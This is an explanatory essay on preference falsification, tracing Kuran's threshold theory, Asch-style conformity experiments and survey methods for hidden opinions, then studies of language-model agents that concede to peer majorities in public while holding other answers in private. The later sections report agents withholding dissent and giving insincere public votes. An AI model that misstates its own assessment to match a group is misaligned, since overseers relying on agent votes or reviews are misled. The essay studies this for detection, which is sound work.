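# Preference falsification in groups of language models and how probes might detect it

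## What preference falsification means for people and for language models

Preference falsification is responding to perceived pressure from others by stating a position one does not hold. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term in *Chameleon voters and public choice* (1987), where he showed how a policy that few people favour in private can win strong public support. The same problem arises with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. When developers have several models discuss a question and agree on an answer, a model facing a unanimous majority often drops its own answer for the majority's. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) ask whether such a model has changed its mind or only its statement, a question that the transcript of the discussion does not settle.

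### One discussion, four quantities

Suppose five AI agents review a software release and must say in turn whether to ship it or wait. A test of the payment code fails on every tenth run. Four of the agents privately think the release should wait. The fifth sees no problem, speaks first and says "ship". The other four then say "ship" too, so the log records a unanimous vote and each agent believes the other four are in favour.

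An agent's held position is the answer it represents internally as its own, which for four of these agents is "wait". Its private answer is the one it gives in a separate exchange that its peers never see. Its stated position is the one it gives in front of the group, and its perceived group position is its estimate of what the other members think. Only the stated position is sure to be in the log. The held position and the private answer match in this example, but they can differ, because a private answer is still an output and an agent could answer "ship" there too while representing "wait".

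If the release really ought to wait, an agent can arrive at "ship" in several ways.

| What happened | Held position | Private answer | Stated position | Perceived group position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | first wait, then ship | ship | ship | ship |
| Preference falsification | wait | wait | ship | usually ship |
| Pluralistic ignorance (a state of the group) | wait, for most members | wait | ship | ship, wrongly |
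| Plain error | ship from the start | ship | ship | any |

The invented group contains one plain error and four falsifications, and the group as a whole is in pluralistic ignorance. Falsification can also occur without pluralistic ignorance, as it would if the four agents all knew that the others wanted to wait but said "ship" because a manager was reading the log. A persuaded agent is as wrong about the release as the others, but its vote matches what it believes.

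### What counts as falsification

Kuran's 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies* defines preference falsification as "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference" (quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*). The private preference is the one a person would express without social pressure. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989), which uses the idea to explain why revolutions surprise even their leaders, equates it with the position a person would take in a secret ballot. A researcher can arrange something like a secret ballot without first settling what a preference is, which makes the definition practical. In Kuran's 1987 model, people decide what to advocate by weighing their private preference, the social pressure on them and the satisfaction they get from integrity. They falsify their preferences when they gain more by it than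 they lose.

Many lies are not preference falsification. Duffy and Lafky (2018), in *Living a Lie*, draw two conditions from Kuran. The lie must be unpleasant for the person who tells it, which excludes white lies, and the motive must be a wish to conform to what most others prefer or seem to prefer. A gay man who stays in the closet, an example Kuran gives in Mounk's interview *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, meets both conditions, while a doctor who softens bad news for a dying patient meets neither. Silence also differs from preference falsification, because someone who says nothing withholds a preference without expressing a false one.

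It is hard to say what would count as unpleasant for a language model, so for agents it is safer to drop the condition about unpleasantness and keep the one about social pressure. Social pressure also separates preference falsification from sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user against its own knowledge. A sycophantic model may also state views it does not hold, but it is answering one person. It has no peers whose views it could misjudge, and its agreement does not enter a vote.

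"Pluralistic ignorance" has been used in two senses. Duffy and Lafky trace the concept to Allport in 1924 and describe people who comply with a norm they privately reject because they mistakenly believe others sincerely support it. Ross and Wang (2025), in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*, start from Katz and colleagues in 1931, for whom the term meant false beliefs about how others behave. They give the example of students who overestimate how much their classmates drink and drink more to keep up. Such a student may have no view on how much people ought to drink, and so no preference to falsify. Ross and Wang would therefore distinguish pluralistic ignorance from preference falsification more sharply than much of the recent literature does. Duffy and Lafky's sense is the useful one for groups of agents, where it means that most members privately reject a position, comply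 with it, and wrongly think the others accept it.

### Giving in and being convinced

The standard experiment on group pressure is Solomon Asch's. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes how seven to nine college students sat in a classroom and said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. All but one were the experimenter's helpers. On 12 of the 18 trials, the helpers all named the same wrong line, and the real subject, who sat near the end, answered after hearing most of them. The task was easy, since people who judged alone were over 99 per cent accurate (Asch, 1956, *Studies of Independence and Conformity*) and the wrong lines differed from the correct length by three quarters of an inch to an inch and three quarters.

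Under pressure, the 123 subjects gave the majority's wrong answer in 36.8 per cent of their judgments. About a quarter of them never did so, and some did nearly every time. The error rate was 3.6 per cent with one opponent, 13.6 per cent with two and 31.8 per cent with three, and larger majorities added little. Subjects with a single truthful ally erred only a quarter as often. Macmillan's textbook chapter *14.2 Effects of Others' Examples and Opinions* reports that later repetitions found somewhat less conformity in North America than in the 1950s, but still a considerable amount everywhere.

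These percentages count spoken answers. Asch learned what the subjects had been thinking by interviewing them afterwards. Some had quickly concluded that they were wrong and the others right. Some had gone along so as not to spoil the experimenter's results. Many suspected that the majority were just following the first speaker, but yielded anyway. Only the first group had been persuaded, though the percentages count all these errors the same way. Some subjects showed the opposite mismatch between belief and answer. They never yielded, even though they had come to believe that the majority was right, because they felt obliged to report what they saw.

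*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) distinguished two motives for conforming. Normative influence is pressure to meet other people's expectations, whether to win approval or to avoid ridicule. Informational influence is "an influence to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality". To separate the two, Deutsch and Gerard reran Asch's task with 101 students and varied how exposed the subject was. Subjects who sat face to face with three confederates made a mean of 7.08 errors in the majority's direction over two series of 18 judgments. When subjects sat behind partitions and pressed buttons, the mean fell to 5.92. The drop may understate the effect of anonymity, since many subjects had not realised that the others could not identify them. Deutsch and Gerard then kept the partitions and offered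 theatre tickets to the most accurate groups. Mean errors more than doubled, to 12.47. Seven of the 15 subjects in that condition mentioned an obligation to the other members, which nobody did in the anonymous condition without a prize. Normative pressure can therefore affect people who are not face to face, and a reward for accuracy can make a group less accurate if members earn it together.

"Winning approval" has no obvious meaning for a language model. The closest testable equivalent of normative influence is agreeing with peers equally often, however unreliable they are. A model that changes its answer only to match peers with a good record is treating their answers as evidence.

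Herbert Kelman concluded from his doctoral research that public conformity and private acceptance are distinct processes with separate causes. In the study, which he recounts in *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (2006), seventh-grade pupils heard a talk on comic books that contradicted their views and then wrote essays. Pupils who were strongly encouraged and promised a reward for agreeing conformed most in their essays, but a later questionnaire showed that pupils given more freedom had changed their attitudes most.

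Kelman later divided acceptance into identification and internalization. Compliance means going along to get a reward or approval from someone, identification means going along to maintain a relationship that matters to one's self-image, and internalization means adopting a view because it fits one's own values. Kelman (1958), *Compliance, identification, and internalization*, tested whether people express the new attitude under different conditions in each case. Black college freshmen heard one of four taped interviews about school segregation, with a speaker who was powerful, attractive, credible or none of these. They then filled in three questionnaires, one under the speaker's surveillance, one with the speaker merely in mind, and one with neither. Agreement with the powerful speaker depended on surveillance, agreement with the attractive speaker depended on having the speaker in mind,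 and agreement with the credible speaker depended on neither.

The private question to an agent derives from that last questionnaire but often recreates only some of its conditions. If the agent can still see the whole discussion when it answers in private, the researcher has removed the surveillance but not the reminder of the speakers. Agreement under those conditions rules out mere compliance with an audience, but it does not show that the agent would give the same answer without the discussion. Studies of agents nevertheless use "internalization" more loosely than Kelman did, for any case in which both the agent's public statement and its private answer move to the majority's position.

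As a rule of thumb, normative influence produces compliance and informational influence produces acceptance. *Chapter 6. Influencing and Conforming*, from an open textbook, says that informational influence normally leads to private acceptance. But the type of influence concerns the motive for conforming, while compliance and acceptance are results, so an experiment on agents has to measure motive and result separately.

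### How a group of models works

A language model reads text in small units, called tokens, and computes which token should come next. An agent is a language model with a prompt, the text that tells it its task and role. Five agents can be copies of the same model with different prompts, such as one for a security reviewer and another for a release manager. They share no memory, so in each round of a discussion a program collects the agents' statements and pastes them into the others' prompts. To get a private answer, the program makes a separate call and doesn't add the result to any agent's prompt. It can make this call from exactly the same point in the discussion at which the agent spoke to the group, which lets experimenters compare the agent's public and private answers in a way they can't with a person.

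The model processes text through a stack of layers, between 32 and 64 of them in the four models that Ni and Zou studied. The numbers it computes in these layers are its activations. They include the residual stream, a running sum at each token that every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, the model converts this sum into a score for each possible next token. A probe is a tool, usually a small trained classifier, that reads information from the activations. Some papers instead use "probe" to mean a private question, whose answer is output like any other.

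Agents sometimes express different views in private than in public. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) put agents into invented workplaces and let them comment off the record. One agent, running on Claude Opus, had given way in a dispute over submitting a manuscript. Off the record, it stood by its original view and said it had given way because of the "reputational stakes" of opposing a senior coauthor. Another, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, described a colleague as "publicly aligned despite their likely private reservations", so its perception of the group's position went beyond what the colleague had said. These remarks closely fit the definition of preference falsification, but the scenarios were built to favour agreement, and a model may write such a confession because the role calls for one.

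Language models can also privately accept a claim that they don't publicly endorse. In *Believed but Not Said* (2026), three adversarial agents spread a false claim. The other agents publicly endorsed it in 19.7 per cent of the turns in which they encountered it, but privately gave the false answer in 51.6 per cent. An observer who assumed that the agents were hiding only objections would have badly misread the group.

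### Why it matters whether agreement is sincere

Developers use groups of agents because they expect agreement to be evidence that an answer is right. In debate, agents exchange answers until they converge. In voting, a program counts their answers, and in mutual checking, one agent reviews another's work. All three methods lose their value if agents agree because others have agreed.

If five agents each answer a yes-or-no question alone, are right 70 per cent of the time, and make independent errors, their majority vote is right about 84 per cent of the time. A unanimous vote multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69. If four of the agents instead repeat whatever the first one says, the vote is right 70 per cent of the time. A unanimous vote then looks the same in the log but multiplies the odds by only 2.3, as a single agent's answer would.

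Real groups fall somewhere in between, and copies of one model start at a disadvantage because they are likely to share blind spots. In their review of earlier work, Ni and Zou note that much of debate's advantage over a single agent comes simply from counting votes, and that similar agents who debate tend to settle on the majority's view even when it is a shared mistake. Withheld dissent makes this worse, because the log doesn't show that one agent noticed the failing test.

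### What it would take for a model to hold a position

Secret ballots are a useful standard for comparison with people's public statements because hardly anyone doubts that voters already hold some view when they vote. It is unclear whether a language model does. If an agent says "ship" to the group and "wait" in private, it may hold the view "wait" and have concealed it from the group, or it may hold no view and have responded differently to two different prompts. The two answers are compatible with both explanations.

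Ross and Wang question the idea of an inner preference even in people. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they treat preferences as attributions that make sense of a person's behaviour over time, and argue that these go beyond anything the most powerful brain probe could discover. On their account, a falsifier is someone who expresses contradictory preferences in different circles. Agents that tell the group one thing and a private questioner another would easily fit this description, but the account gives little basis for deciding which answer, if either, is the agent's own.

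A definition of "held" for models therefore has to name observations that could show that an agent does not hold an answer. The agent should give the answer before any peer has spoken, and give it again, in different wordings, after the audience and the discussion are removed. A probe should find the answer in the activations while the agent is stating something else, and changing that representation should change what the agent says. An agent might pass some of these tests and fail others. It is disputed whether passing all of them would amount to belief. Ni and Zou found traces of the original reasoning in agents that had given in, but they describe what they found as "a represented premise, not a belief".

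## How people hide opinions in groups and how researchers find out

Researchers cannot observe a person's private opinion directly either. Economists have worked out when people benefit from hiding their opinions. Psychologists and pollsters have looked for questions that people can answer honestly without revealing their individual views.

### When a person speaks up

In *Private Truths, Public Lies*, Kuran divides what a person gets from a public position into three kinds of utility. Intrinsic utility is the value of the outcome itself, such as the policy the group adopts. Reputational utility comes from how others react, and expressive utility comes from having spoken truthfully. One citizen's statement hardly changes what a whole country does, so Kuran's 1989 model of revolution omits intrinsic utility and includes only the trade-off between reputation and integrity. Intrinsic utility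 matters more in a committee of five, where one honest vote can change the decision.

The model places every opinion on a scale from 0, the government's position, to 1, the opposition's. A person with private preference x who publicly declares y gets

V(y) = R(y) + N(1 − |x − y|)

Here R is reputational utility and N is the utility of integrity, which is greatest when y equals x. R grows with the share of people on the declared side, since members of a camp give one another company, support and a sense of importance. For simplicity, Kuran assumes that everyone sides with either the government or the opposition. If a person expects a share S of the population to side with the opposition, siding with the government is worth f(1 − S) + N(1 − x) and siding with the opposition is worth F(S) + N(x), where f and F are the rewards from the government and opposition camps respectively. The person's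 threshold is the value of S at which these sums are equal.

Suppose each camp's reputational reward equals its expected share of support, and the utility of integrity equals the closeness of the declared position to the private one. If S is the opposition's expected share and x is a person's private preference, from 0 for the government to 1 for the opposition, then supporting the opposition gives a utility of S + x and supporting the government gives (1 − S) + (1 − x). The person therefore sides with the opposition once S reaches 1 − x. Someone with a private preference of 0.8 does so when she expects 20 per cent of the population to be in opposition. If the reputational rewards double, she waits for 35 per cent, while someone at 0.2 switches at 65 per cent instead of 80. Stronger pressure thus keeps sincere critics quiet for longer, but it also makes people who privately prefer the government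 switch sooner once the opposition is winning.

People with the same opinion can also have different thresholds for speaking, if one of them depends more on the goodwill of others. An observer therefore can't tell from someone's silence what they think or how close they are to speaking.

The idea of a threshold is older than Kuran's theory. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must make a decision before that person does. In its best-known example, 100 people have thresholds for joining a riot that run from 0 to 99. The person at 0 starts, the person at 1 follows, and so on until all 100 riot. If the person at 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the person at 0 would riot alone. An observer might conclude that the first crowd was full of radicals and the second was peaceful, even though they differ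 only in one person's threshold.

### Why hidden opposition surfaces suddenly

Kuran (1991), in *Now out of Never*, used thresholds to explain the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989. In his example, each of ten citizens joins the opposition once a certain percentage of the population openly supports it. The first has a threshold of 0 and opposes the government whatever the others do, which puts open opposition at 10 per cent. The next two have thresholds of 20 per cent, so nobody else joins.

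Suppose that one of those two has a bad experience at a ministry and her threshold falls from 20 to 10. She joins, and open opposition rises to 20 per cent. That is enough for the third citizen to join, which raises it to 30 per cent and leads the fourth to join. This continues until nine of the ten are in opposition and only the last citizen, whose threshold is 100, still supports the government. The table gives this case and two variants.

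| Thresholds of the ten citizens (per cent) | Where open opposition settles |
|---|---|
| 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 10 per cent |
| 0, **10**, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 90 per cent |
| 0, **10**, **30**, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 20 per cent |
| 0, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 60, 100 | 10 per cent |

In the third row, the same bad experience at the ministry leads to little further opposition, because the third citizen is slightly more cautious. The citizens in the last row are much more willing to revolt than those in the first, with an average threshold of 30 instead of 47. Yet open opposition is 10 per cent in both, so someone watching the streets could not tell the two populations apart.

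Kuran proposed a measure of this hidden readiness, which he calls revolutionary potential. It is the size of the shift that a revolution would bring minus the rise in expected opposition needed to trigger it, both as fractions of the largest possible shift. Suppose two countries have no open opposition. In one, expected opposition above 20 per cent would raise open opposition to 100 per cent, so the potential is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. In the other, expected opposition above 50 per cent would raise open opposition to 80 per cent, so the potential is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Calculating the potential requires knowing the distribution of private preferences, which people are hiding.

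The revolutions that Kuran examined surprised even people with good reason to expect them. Sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fell in January 1979, a CIA study judged his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who directed the revolution from exile, told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Early in 1917, Lenin told a Swiss audience that older men like himself would not live to see a revolution in Russia. *Now out of Never* reports that when the Allensbach Institute asked East Germans in early 1990 whether they had expected a peaceful revolution a year earlier, 76 per cent said it had taken them completely by surprise.

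A minor or even welcome event can start a cascade. The Shah had given the press more freedom and opened some military trials to the public, apparently to pre-empt American pressure over human rights. Such measures please people, but they also make dissent less risky, which lowers everyone's threshold. In Petrograd, the Russian capital, the crowd of 23 February 1917 formed by coincidence, and the monarchy fell within four days. Rumours of a shortage had produced food queues, a large industrial complex had locked out 20,000 workers, off-duty soldiers were looking for distraction, and women left their factories early to march for Women's Day.

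Agreement after a revolution deserves as much suspicion as agreement before it, because supporters of the old government now have reason to say they always opposed it. Kuran argues that new regimes so often turn on people who marched for them because the leaders know how quickly their predecessors' support vanished and cannot tell which of their own supporters are sincere. Most politically significant Iranians rushed to join the Shah's single party when he founded it, and many said after his fall that they had resented doing so. Kuran points out that people who served a toppled regime gain by saying this. Even after ordinary elections, more people claim to have voted for the winner than did. Asking people later what they really thought is therefore a weak way to measure preference falsification, and some of that weakness applies to Asch's interviews with subjects who had just given in.

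### Explaining a revolution before it happens

Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, objects that an observer can identify preference falsification only after an uprising, because until then citizens who hide their discontent look the same as contented ones. He also warns that the concept makes it easy to read one's own views into other people's silence. His example is Kuran's claim that Americans hid their doubts about affirmative action "behind a veneer of public consent", which Slee expects many readers to find exaggerated.

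Kuran replies that his theory predicts these surprises. In *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*, Kuran (1995) argues that revolutions will keep surprising the world as long as people falsify their preferences. A theory that accurately forecast revolutions, including their timing, would refute this claim. He has since maintained this position. In *The Logic of Revolutions*, Kuran and Romero (2019) argue that revolutions are unpredictable because nobody can observe some of the main factors that determine whether a person joins a protest.

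This reply answers the objection that no evidence could count against the theory, but it doesn't answer Slee's point about particular countries. Revolutions might be unpredictable even if nobody hid anything, because opinions can change quickly and armies can disintegrate by accident. Computer simulations can't settle the matter either. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) describes experiments with simulated citizens that test Kuran's explanation of why political cascades are possible but rare. Such experiments can show which conditions favour a cascade, but they start from citizens who already have hidden preferences and thresholds.

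Evidence from before the event would be a better answer. Kuran conceded in 1989 that such data were scarce, and thought researchers had not collected them because no theory had given them a reason to. He also warned that publishing an estimate could change the outcome, since news of high revolutionary potential might set off a revolution or prompt the government to prevent one. Some governments seem to have understood this danger. Communist Czechoslovakia ran opinion polls, but each issue of the official bulletin carried a reminder to researchers that it was "not meant for the public, which means not even for your friends", according to a passage cited in *Now out of Never*.

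The theory also doesn't fully explain why anyone dissents first. Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït (2024), in *Revolutions and rational choice*, note that Kuran explains why others follow, but has to assume that someone will begin even though they will lose more than they can expect to gain. He suggests that such people overestimate their influence or feel morally bound to act. Courtois and colleagues find neither suggestion convincing. They argue that someone who knows nothing of other people's private opinions has no grounds to expect a cascade, and that if people who are willing to sacrifice themselves still wait for a signal, it is unclear how willing they were. Their argument about influence is too strict, because people can have a rough idea of what others think. On Kuran's account, Khomeini sensed that discontent was widespread without knowing how widespread, and the speed of the opposition's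 growth surprised him too. But the ten-person example doesn't explain why the first person dissents, because it simply assigns one citizen a threshold of zero.

Kuran also assumes that dissent becomes safer as more people join in. Slee points out that Tiananmen Square did not become safer as the crowd grew, because a government can ignore a small protest but not a large one. When the state does the punishing, visible dissent might frighten some people into staying at home. The assumption is more plausible when other members of the group punish dissenters through ridicule or exclusion, since each person who changes sides leaves one fewer to punish the rest. This describes committees better than dictatorships, and also groups of agents, if anything like social pressure acts on them.

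### People who misjudge their own group

Slee's objection is much weaker when researchers measure private opinions and perceived group positions at the same time. Prentice and Miller (1993) did this in *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus*. In their first study, 132 Princeton undergraduates rated how comfortable they were with students' drinking habits, and how comfortable the average student was, on a scale from 1 to 11. They rated themselves at about 5.3 on average and the average student at about 7. If the sample was representative, the average student's actual comfort was also about 5.3, so the students overestimated it. A second study found that students also overestimated their friends' comfort.

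A third study followed students over a term and found that the men's own attitudes moved towards what they had wrongly taken to be the norm, while the women's did not. Researchers who surveyed students at the end of the term would have found less hidden disagreement and could have concluded that the norm was sincere, although hardly anyone had privately held that opinion at the start. In a fourth study, students who felt out of step with campus opinion also felt more alienated from the university, even though most of the difference was imagined.

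Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and brought them together in sessions of about 30 from the same part of the city. In an anonymous online questionnaire, 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. Each man then guessed how many of the others in the room had agreed, and about three quarters guessed too low. The researchers went on to correct this misperception and see what people did.

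The experimenters told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure for their session. Every man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches Saudi women with employers. Among the men told the true figure, 32 per cent chose the service, compared with 23 per cent of the others. Three to five months later, 16 per cent of the wives of the men told the figure had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent of the other wives, and about 6 per cent had been to an interview, compared with 1 per cent. The difference in how many had found such work was too small to distinguish from chance.

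The correction contained no information about jobs or wages, so the men's beliefs about one another must have been holding some of them back. The correction may have removed a normative influence, the fear of the neighbours' disapproval, or added an informational one by persuading men that the idea was good. The normative explanation is likelier for most of the men, because 87 per cent already agreed with the idea before they heard the correction.

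Much of the literature on pluralistic ignorance supports weaker conclusions than these two papers do. *Pluralistic Ignorance Research in Psychology* (Sargent and Newman, 2021), a critical survey, documents wide variation in topics and methods, and defines the term so broadly that a finding of pluralistic ignorance need not involve anyone hiding an opinion. The usual method compares people's average description of themselves with their average description of others, and a gap appears if people either misjudge others or flatter themselves. For example, a student who enjoys heavy drinking but understates this to a psychologist adds to the apparent misperception.

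People can also overestimate how much others agree with them. Bursztyn and Yang (2022) pooled the evidence in *Misperceptions About Others* and found that mistakes about other people are common and mostly lean in one direction on a given question. They also found that people's own views strongly predict what they think others believe. Someone who projects their opinion onto the group will expect more agreement than there is, whereas pluralistic ignorance leads them to expect less. Researchers who find public conformity therefore can't assume that group members misread each other, and have to ask them what they think the others believe.

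### Asking without exposing the person who answers

All of this depends on getting honest private answers. The simplest method is to randomly assign people to answer either in front of an audience or anonymously. The difference between the two groups' answers estimates how much the audience changes what people say. This works only if respondents believe they are anonymous, and many of Deutsch and Gerard's subjects did not, even though they sat behind partitions. In a country where the police might be listening, respondents have little reason to trust a pollster's promise of anonymity. Researchers have therefore designed questions that protect respondents even if the pollster or anyone else sees their answers.

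In a list experiment, the pollster gives half the sample a short list of names or statements and asks how many they support, but not which. The other half gets the same list with the sensitive item added. The difference between the two average counts is the estimated share of people who support the added item. If the short list averages 1.1 and the longer one 1.9, that share is about 80 per cent. The estimate is correct if the groups are alike, the extra item doesn't affect how people judge the rest, and people report their counts honestly.

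This protection fails for respondents who support every item on the list or none of them. An honest count would reveal their view of the sensitive item, so they have a reason to lie. Designers limit the problem by choosing the other items so that few respondents will support all of them or none of them.

The method is also imprecise. With 1,000 respondents in two equal groups and counts that typically vary by about one item, the standard error of the estimate is about 6 percentage points. If 80 per cent of the same 1,000 people said yes to a direct question, the standard error would be 1.3 points. Protecting respondents is worth the lost precision only when many of them would lie if asked directly. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) combined three decades of list experiments in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* and found that direct questions were typically off by less than 10 points, and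 in some fields hardly at all.

In *Is Putin's Popularity Real?*, Frye, Gehlbach, Marquardt and Reuter (2017) used the technique to test whether Russians' stated support for Vladimir Putin was sincere. Polls in early 2015 put his approval well above 80 per cent, and sceptics suspected that respondents were afraid to answer otherwise. The researchers added Putin to lists of other politicians, one of which consisted of the former leaders Stalin, Brezhnev and Yeltsin. They estimated his support at about 80 per cent, within 10 points of the direct answers, and concluded that most of the approval was sincere.

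They also ran placebo lists, with an added item that nobody had reason to lie about. These lists should have given the same figures as direct questions, but the figures were somewhat lower. People apparently undercount when a list gets longer, an error known as artificial deflation. This became a serious problem when Frye and colleagues (2023) repeated the study in *Is Putin's Popularity (Still) Real?* The new lists put Putin's support 10 to 20 points below the polls, but the placebo lists again came out too low, so respondents' fear, careless counting or both might explain the gap.

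The same doubt applies to more striking results. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, report that direct questions routinely find over 90 per cent support for the Chinese government, while their list experiments put support for the Communist Party between 50 and 70 per cent. They consider even this an upper bound, since some respondents may not trust the list. Deflation, however, would mean that true support is higher than the list experiments suggest. Deflation alone probably can't explain a gap of 20 to 40 points, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

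**Randomised response.** Stanley Warner (1965), in *Randomized Response*, protected people by letting chance choose the question. Each respondent spins a pointer that the interviewer can't see. With probability p it lands on "I belong to group A", and otherwise on "I do not belong to group A". The respondent says only whether the statement is true. If π is the share of people who belong to A, the expected share of "yes" answers is

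λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π)

The researcher knows p and observes λ, so solving for π gives

π = (λ + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

Suppose that p is 0.7 and 42 per cent of respondents say "yes". The prevalence is then (0.42 + 0.7 − 1) / (1.4 − 1) = 0.12 / 0.4, or 30 per cent. As a check, the 30 per cent of respondents who belong to A say "yes" with probability 0.7, which makes 21 per cent of the sample. The other 70 per cent say "yes" with probability 0.3, which makes another 21 per cent, for a total of 42 per cent.

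In this example, a researcher cannot be sure from one person's answer whether that person belongs to A. Half of the people who say "yes" are outside A, and about 16 per cent of those who say "no" are in it. Individual answers would reveal more if p were closer to 1, while a value closer to 0.5 would protect people better. At exactly 0.5, however, the formula divides by zero and the answers contain no information about the group.

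Privacy therefore requires a larger sample. At p = 0.7 and a true prevalence of 30 per cent, the estimate has about seven times the variance it would have if people answered a direct question honestly, so the researcher needs about seven times as many people for the same precision.

List experiments also usually cannot identify individuals. A respondent who reports supporting two of four politicians may or may not support the president. Researchers can compare estimated rates across large subgroups, such as older and younger respondents, but they cannot tell which individuals are hiding an opinion unless a count of none or all reveals a respondent's view. This makes the methods safe to answer. It also limits how useful they could be for groups of language models, where developers may want to know which agent withheld an objection.

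Randomised response can fail because respondents distrust it or do not follow its instructions. *When and Why Randomized Response Techniques (Fail to) Elicit the Truth* (John, Loewenstein, Acquisti and Vosgerau, 2018) reports nine experiments. People worried that others would take an innocent "yes" for an admission, so they said "no" even when the instructions called for "yes". Some of the resulting estimates were lower than those from direct questions, and some were negative, which is impossible for a real prevalence. In the example above, the estimate would be negative if fewer than 30 per cent of respondents said "yes".

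A few studies can check such estimates against a known result. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016), in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, asked Mississippi voters how they had voted in a 2011 referendum on an anti-abortion amendment and compared the answers with the official count. Direct questions considerably underestimated the vote against the amendment. The list experiment came closer to the official count, and randomised response came closer still. So the techniques can recover opinions that people hide, though they may not work as well for other topics or populations.

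*The Bogus Pipeline* (Jones and Sigall, 1971) describes a method meant to get an honest answer from each individual. The experimenter attached electrodes to a subject's arm and claimed that a machine, which in fact measured nothing, could reveal the subject's true attitude from tiny muscle movements. To make this convincing, the experimenter first had the machine appear to read the subject's opinions on other questions, using answers secretly copied from a questionnaire the subject had already filled in. The subject then had to predict what the machine would show on the sensitive question. Subjects who didn't want the machine to expose them as liars had a reason to predict truthfully.

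Sigall and Page (1971) applied the technique to racial attitudes in *Current Stereotypes*. White students who believed the machine could detect their true attitudes described Black Americans less favourably, and Americans in general more favourably, than students who used an ordinary rating scale. Roese and Jamieson (1993) reviewed 31 studies in *Twenty Years of Bogus Pipeline Research* and found that the procedure reliably shifted people's answers toward what researchers took to be the honest ones.

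Researchers usually assume which way people misreport their opinions. In studies using Jones and Sigall's fake lie detector, they expected students to hide prejudice, so they counted more prejudiced answers as more truthful. But students wired to the machine may also have guessed what the experimenter hoped to find. Without an independent record of what a subject thinks, a changed answer shows only that the machine had an effect. A probe on a language model would have to actually detect opinions, which Jones and Sigall's machine only appeared to do, and it would also need checking against something other than its builder's expectations.

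## What models say to the group and what they say in private

### What makes a model give way

Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, separated normative from informational influence by giving a model the same scenario and changing one sentence of the prompt. They told the model that it was one of 20 people voting on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. The prompt gave the model a "current private preference", such as the apple, and said that a few people the model had asked informally all preferred the banana. One version said that the ballot was secret, and another said that everyone would see how each person voted. Neither fruit is the right answer and the reported opinions are the same in both versions, so any extra votes for the banana in the public ballot must come from the sentence about who sees the votes.

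In further versions, the researchers kept the ballot named and told the models whether the vote would count in a performance review, or whether the voters would go on working together. To compare these factors with informational influence, they also told the models whether the peers had seen the room and its lighting. They ran each condition 120 times. The table shows whether each model switched to the peers' fruit more often when the stated factor was present.

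| Model | Named ballot | Performance review | Continuing team | Better-informed peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| GPT-4o mini | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Llama 3.1 70B | yes | yes | no (already at 100 per cent) | yes |
| GPT-5.1 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | no | no | no |

GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the named ballot alone but switched much more often when the vote counted in a performance review. Llama 3.1 8B did not respond even to better-informed peers, so it may seem independent only because little in the prompt affected its vote besides its assigned preference.

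Five of the six models therefore changed their votes for an audience, but it is less clear that they hid a preference. The experimenters wrote the preference for the apple into the prompt, and nothing shows that the models represented it as their own. They may have voted as they would expect a person in that meeting to vote. The effect on the group's decision is the same either way, because a vote that depends on a performance review is weak evidence about the fruit.

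The researchers could also direct the effect at a particular speaker. Four models voted with a speaker more often after reading that colleagues had followed that speaker in earlier meetings. Three models also favoured a stranger whose shirt was the same colour as the influential speaker's. The evidence for this shirt-colour effect is weaker, because two models never switched in that test and one favoured a stranger in a different colour.

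Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six newer models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. To make the task as easy for a language model as comparing lines is for people, they used ten sentences with a missing word. In one, the missing word describes how a surgeon remains despite the chaos in the emergency room. Each model filled each blank 100 times. It might write "calm" most often and "composed" sometimes, but never "puzzled". The researchers then put pairs of such words into multiple-choice questions. The model answered each question 100 times alone, and 100 times after reading that one, two, five or ten other participants had all picked the word it chose less often.

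When the model had used both words itself, ten participants raised the share of answers that went to the less favoured word by 49 percentage points on average. Words the model had never used gained 30 points if they were close in meaning to its favourite word, 24 if they were somewhat close, and none if they were far. Across the six models, the gain for words they had used themselves ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. On average, five participants had about the same effect as ten, much as Asch found that a majority of three was nearly as effective as a larger one.

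Rajasekaran and Vasileiou describe the pull towards a word the model already uses as informational and the pull towards an unused word as closer to normative. They conclude that conformity is stronger in the informational setting. But these labels describe the words, and the experiment never varied whether anyone was watching or the consequences of disagreeing, so its result is compatible with that of Bito and colleagues. The result does suggest a limit on conformity, since the participants moved these models between answers that were already plausible, whereas Asch's subjects often named a line that was visibly wrong.

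### How much conformity needs a speaker

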